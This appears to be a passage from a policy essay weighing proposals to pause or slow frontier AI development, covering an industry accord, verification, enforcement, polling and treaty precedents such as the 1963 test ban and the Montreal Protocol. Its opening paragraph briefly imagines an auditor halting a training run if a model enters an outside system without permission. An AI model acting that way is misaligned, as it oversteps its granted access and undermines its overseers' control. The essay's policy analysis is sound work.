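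A version that passed the test would not need to be much longer. It might require each company to appoint an auditor from an approved list by 1 January, give the auditor access to every training run above 10^26 FLOP, and suspend any run within 24 hours if the auditor reports that the model has entered an outside system without permission. An agency would receive the reports and could fine a company for each day of delay. Lawyers could dispute every number, but the terms would be specific enough to make clear what was in dispute.

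The accord also differs from a CFIUS agreement in the incentive to sign. Their contents are fairly close, since the US Treasury, which chairs CFIUS, lists board-level oversight and controls on access to sensitive technology among the committee's usual terms. Companies accept those terms because they want CFIUS to approve a purchase, but the White House asked the six companies to sign without making anything they wanted conditional on it. The government may gain more leverage from a new federal framework, which *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) describes as a de facto licensing system for AI models. In mid-October, the administration had not yet released the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covers.

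### A rule that nobody could apply

Like the accord, the pause campaigns have been vaguely worded. David Manheim complained in *What's in a Pause?* (2023) that people were arguing for and against a pause without agreeing on what it would stop. The 2023 letter, for example, would have stopped the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4", while the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published within days, referred to models "larger than GPT-4".

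A ban on models more powerful than GPT-4 is different from a ban on models trained with more compute than GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. DeepSeek's V3, released at the end of 2024, took about a sixth of that and is the better model, so the first rule would have forbidden it and the second would have allowed it. In 2023 a laboratory that wanted to comply could not have applied either rule with confidence, because OpenAI had kept GPT-4's size and training compute secret.

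It is also hard to tell when the ban proposed in the 2025 statement would apply and when it could be lifted. Nobody can tell before training whether a model will be superintelligent, and the statement does not name an organization to declare a scientific consensus or measure public support. An executive order of 29 September 2026 has since made the word "superintelligence" less useful too. It directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as far as the law allows, and to propose a definition within 60 days. In official American usage, a ban on superintelligence could now be read as a ban on AI in general.

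Supporters reply that an open letter is the wrong place for a definition. A text that tens of thousands of people can sign has to be short, and Bannon and Rice would probably not have agreed on a FLOP limit. Specialists can write the rule afterwards, as the MIRI draft shows. This is a fair answer for a statement of principle, but a weaker one for the 2023 letter, which asked laboratories to act immediately and so needed a rule they could already follow.

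### Work that moves and chips that pile up

A well-defined halt can fail too, if the work continues somewhere else. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose argued that a pause in some countries would push research into secrecy or to countries with weaker safety standards. Even a worldwide pause, she argued, would let chips and ideas accumulate, and developers could cause a sudden jump in capabilities by using them all at once when it ended. She also thought that safety researchers need access to ever stronger models, since they learn most from testing their methods on real systems.

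Restrictions have sometimes displaced the activity they targeted. The superpowers moved their nuclear tests underground after the 1963 test ban, and Chinese companies rented chips abroad after the United States restricted chip exports in 2022.

The size of the jump depends on the length of the pause. Suppose the stock of AI chips doubles every year and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. Developers' effective compute would then grow sixfold a year, so it could jump by a factor of about 2.4 after a six-month pause and 36 after a two-year pause. This objection therefore applies much less to the six-month pause the letter proposed than it would to a long halt that covered only training.

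The larger jump would only bring developers to the point they would have reached without a pause, probably somewhat later. But they would skip the models in between and lose the chance to notice a problem while it was still small. Whether that is worse than no pause depends on what people learn from intermediate models and what they do with the extra time.

The best reply is to design the halt to meet the objection, as the MIRI draft does by restricting research on algorithms and allowing for a cap on chip production. A treaty can also lift its limits in stages, for example by requiring developers to stop and test after every tripling of compute. Demand for chips might fall during a long halt, although companies would still buy them to run existing models. None of this addresses the objection that development would move to countries outside the agreement, which only more members or tighter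 control of chips can address.

### From an opinion poll to a decision

Public support seems to be the campaigns' greatest strength. The Future of Life Institute published a national US poll alongside its 2025 statement. Only 5 percent of respondents supported the current unregulated development, 73 percent wanted robust regulation, and 64 percent thought nobody should develop superintelligence before scientists agree it is safe and controllable.

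Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He got that figure by subtracting the 5 percent who liked the status quo, so it includes everyone who was undecided or wanted some other change. The 64 percent is the better measure of support for the statement, but the question behind it made safety sound like a condition with no drawbacks. It did not test whether people would accept the halt if it hurt the stock market, or if they suspected China of cheating. The institute was also campaigning for the prohibition when it commissioned the poll. That doesn't invalidate the results, but it would be useful to have a neutral pollster repeat the question.

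Even if the 64 percent figure is exactly right, the statement includes no request for a legislature to pass a bill or a government to open negotiations, so a sympathetic politician can agree with it and do nothing. The senators who would vote on a treaty consider how strongly voters feel as well as how many of them agree. Most people who tell a pollster they want AI regulated may vote on other issues.

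Campaigners can answer that pressure usually has to come before policy. Public alarm about fallout preceded the 1963 test ban, and politicians may need to see broad support before they work on a treaty. That answer is stronger if the campaign also asks for something that someone in office can grant. For example, if it asks a senator to support a budget line for verification research, voters can find out whether the senator did.

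### Seeing a breach and stopping it

The 2023 letter called for a "verifiable" pause, and the accord calls for audits. Both measures can detect violations without ensuring that anyone stops them. Under the Iran nuclear deal, inspectors measured each breach accurately, but governments failed to agree on a response.

The deterrence condition from the first section assumed that a violator loses the gain from cheating if somebody catches it in time. Under an arrangement like the accord, a company that an auditor catches breaking the rules keeps what it gained, for instance a stronger model released a few months earlier. Only damage to its reputation, R, counts against that, and cheating is a losing bet when

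pR > G

If the chance of detection, p, is 0.8, the damage, R, has to be 1.25 times the gain. That is five times the penalty needed when the gain can be taken away. If the auditor's report stays private, R may be close to zero, in which case no detection rate is high enough.

The 2023 letter was stronger on this point than its critics usually acknowledge, because it called for governments to impose the moratorium if laboratories refused. It did not say which governments should act or under what law. Amodei's embedded evaluators could spot a dangerous run early, but they would need either the authority to halt it or a quick way to reach someone who has that authority.

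Defenders of transparency reply that publicity can partly substitute for a penalty, because customers may leave, investors may worry and employees may resign. Those pressures matter to a company that sells to the public, but they are much weaker for a military laboratory, and weaker still when every competitor has a similar record. Just Security described the general problem when it wrote that the voluntary system of pre-release review that Trump ordered in June can't "bind the developer who would rather not be bound."

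### Tools without will, and will without tools

In the test ban talks, the scientists in Geneva agreed within weeks, but the governments then argued about inspections for five years. This suggests that even a good monitoring device may not make the politics easy, although advocates with a technical background sometimes hope it will.

Even when leaders want an agreement, they still have to work out how to verify it. Trump and Xi apparently both wanted the promise of human control over military AI, but neither can safely rely on it without a way to check that the other is keeping it.

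In both cases, verification tools and political will affect each other. A reliable way to check whether China is complying would answer Vice President Vance's worry about pausing alone, though perhaps not his other worries. Political interest brings money and access to data centres, which engineers need to test monitoring devices under realistic conditions. So a plan can reasonably start with either one, as long as it doesn't assume the other is already in place.

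### What the time is for

Even if a pause keeps anyone from training a stronger model for two years, the risk returns when it ends unless something has changed in the meantime. The 2025 statement sets conditions for ending the prohibition but does not specify who would do the work of meeting them. The 2023 letter did assign tasks, but its proposed six-month pause would have left very little time for them. California, for example, did not pass SB 53, its law on frontier developers, until September 2025.

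Fist, Khan and colleagues, who work with the Institute for Progress, offer a more developed plan in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, their reply to the employees' July letter. They worry mainly about AI systems that do AI research without human help. Governments would first specify thresholds at which this automation is likely to pose severe risks. A developer that crossed one would have incentives to move people and chips from the most dangerous research to work that makes further automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI faster.

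This plan would use the time from the first day, because resources taken from one activity go straight to another. It would also cost companies less than leaving chips idle. Its weakness is that compliance is hard to observe. A threshold for automated research applies to work inside a laboratory, which is harder to see than a cluster or a training run, and a company could easily relabel one kind of research as another. Fist and colleagues are themselves not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, and they fear that governments would implement it badly.

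### The same standard for critics

Arguments against a pause can be as vague as arguments for one. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* accepts that AI carries immense risks but says the safety movement's ideas cannot meaningfully reduce them. It argues that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a poor model for AI because it did not stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy thought in 1963 might have them in the 1970s. The treaty did not stop the spread completely, and other things helped limit it, including American security guarantees to allies. But it is still hard to call the treaty a failure if the standard is whether risk fell. The comparison would be a stronger objection if it accounted for how AI differs. A country that breaks an AI agreement might get a system that it can copy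 without limit, rather than the few bombs it would get by breaking a nuclear one.

In Lawfare, McBride and Thierer (2025) warned that a badly made international agreement on AI could undermine the peace, security or prosperity it is meant to advance. That is true of any treaty, so it becomes an argument against a particular proposal only when a critic explains which rule would cause the harm and how. Belrose did this for displacement and accumulating hardware, so treaty designers have been able to answer her with specific changes.

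Some objections concern motives. *Incumbent Advantage* argues that the large laboratories support safety rules because smaller competitors could not afford to follow them, and that the accord lets the signatories write those rules in advance. The accord does say that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Whatever the companies intend, legislators can estimate the effect on competitors from the text. If four layers of audit would cost every developer $5 million a year, for example, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.025% of it on audits, while one with $10 million would spend half. A revenue threshold like California's would remove most of that burden without changing the safety case for the audits.

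### Whether to start weak

People who want a strong pause disagree about whether a weak one would help. Some fear it would push AI development into secrecy, use up public patience and let politicians claim they have dealt with the problem. Others think institutions have to start with an imperfect agreement, and that waiting for the ideal one leaves too little time to develop ways to verify it.

Wildeford wrote *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* from the Paris AI summit in February 2025, where several companies presented new safety frameworks. He called voluntary commitments a better place to start than people might think, but added that stronger measures would soon be necessary. The accord of September 2026 gives some support to critics of this view. More than three years after its first voluntary commitments, the White House obtained another voluntary set, which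 the former CFIUS official finds less detailed than those of 2023.

Resolving the disagreement depends mainly on whether a weak pause would make a strong one more or less likely. Suppose a strong pause would lower the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points and has a 30 percent chance of being adopted, for an expected benefit of three points. A weak pause directly lowers the risk by only half a point. If it also raises the chance of a strong pause to 40 percent, the total expected benefit is 4.5 points. If it lowers that chance to 20 percent, the total is 2.5 points, which is worse than doing nothing. In this example, the weak pause does more harm than good if it reduces the chance of a strong one by more than five percentage points.

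A limited treaty sometimes leads quickly to a stronger one, but not always. The 1963 partial test ban ended most of the public's worry about fallout, but a treaty banning all nuclear tests was not ready for signature until 1996 and has never entered into force. By contrast, members of the Montreal Protocol agreed in 1987 to cut the main ozone-destroying chemicals by only half, and three years later they agreed to phase them out.

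The Montreal Protocol had two advantages that an AI agreement could partly copy. Unlike the test ban, it required its members to review the limits regularly in light of new scientific evidence, so tightening them was routine and did not need a new campaign. Industry was also developing substitutes, which made each further cut cheaper.

By this comparison, the six-month pause would have been a poor first step. It would have expired by default, with no review to strengthen it, and left no registers or inspections behind. It might also have delayed AI development by less than six months. Companies could have kept buying chips, preparing data and testing new methods, so a training run due to start in the fifth month would have been delayed by only one month. The modest US–China bargain on announcing large training runs would restrain nobody at first, but it would leave records and working relationships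 that a later cap could use.

The case for waiting is also weaker for research than for restrictions. Fist and colleagues want governments to fund verification technology now, so that countries that distrust each other could make an agreement if they later wanted one. They warn that their own pacing plan will be impossible to carry out without preparation. Suppose a method takes three years to develop, which is within Scher and Thiergart's range for re-running training and for secure add-on processors. If governments fund it today and decide in two years that they need a pause, they will have to wait one more year for it, instead of the three years they would wait if they funded it only after that decision.

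Someone who thinks a pause would be a mistake can accept this research, because it limits nobody's training runs and would cost little compared with what companies spend on chips. Fist and colleagues chose their recommendations partly because they would be worth having even if the danger proves small. The research also can't drive AI development underground, since it imposes no limits for developers to evade.

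They also recommend that the United States extend its lead over China, to gain time for managing risks and more influence in negotiations. A longer lead would let American companies slow down for a while without falling behind. But, like the export controls, it would also give both governments less reason to accept a cap. If Washington extends its lead while it builds the verification tools, Beijing may no longer want an agreement by the time the tools are ready.
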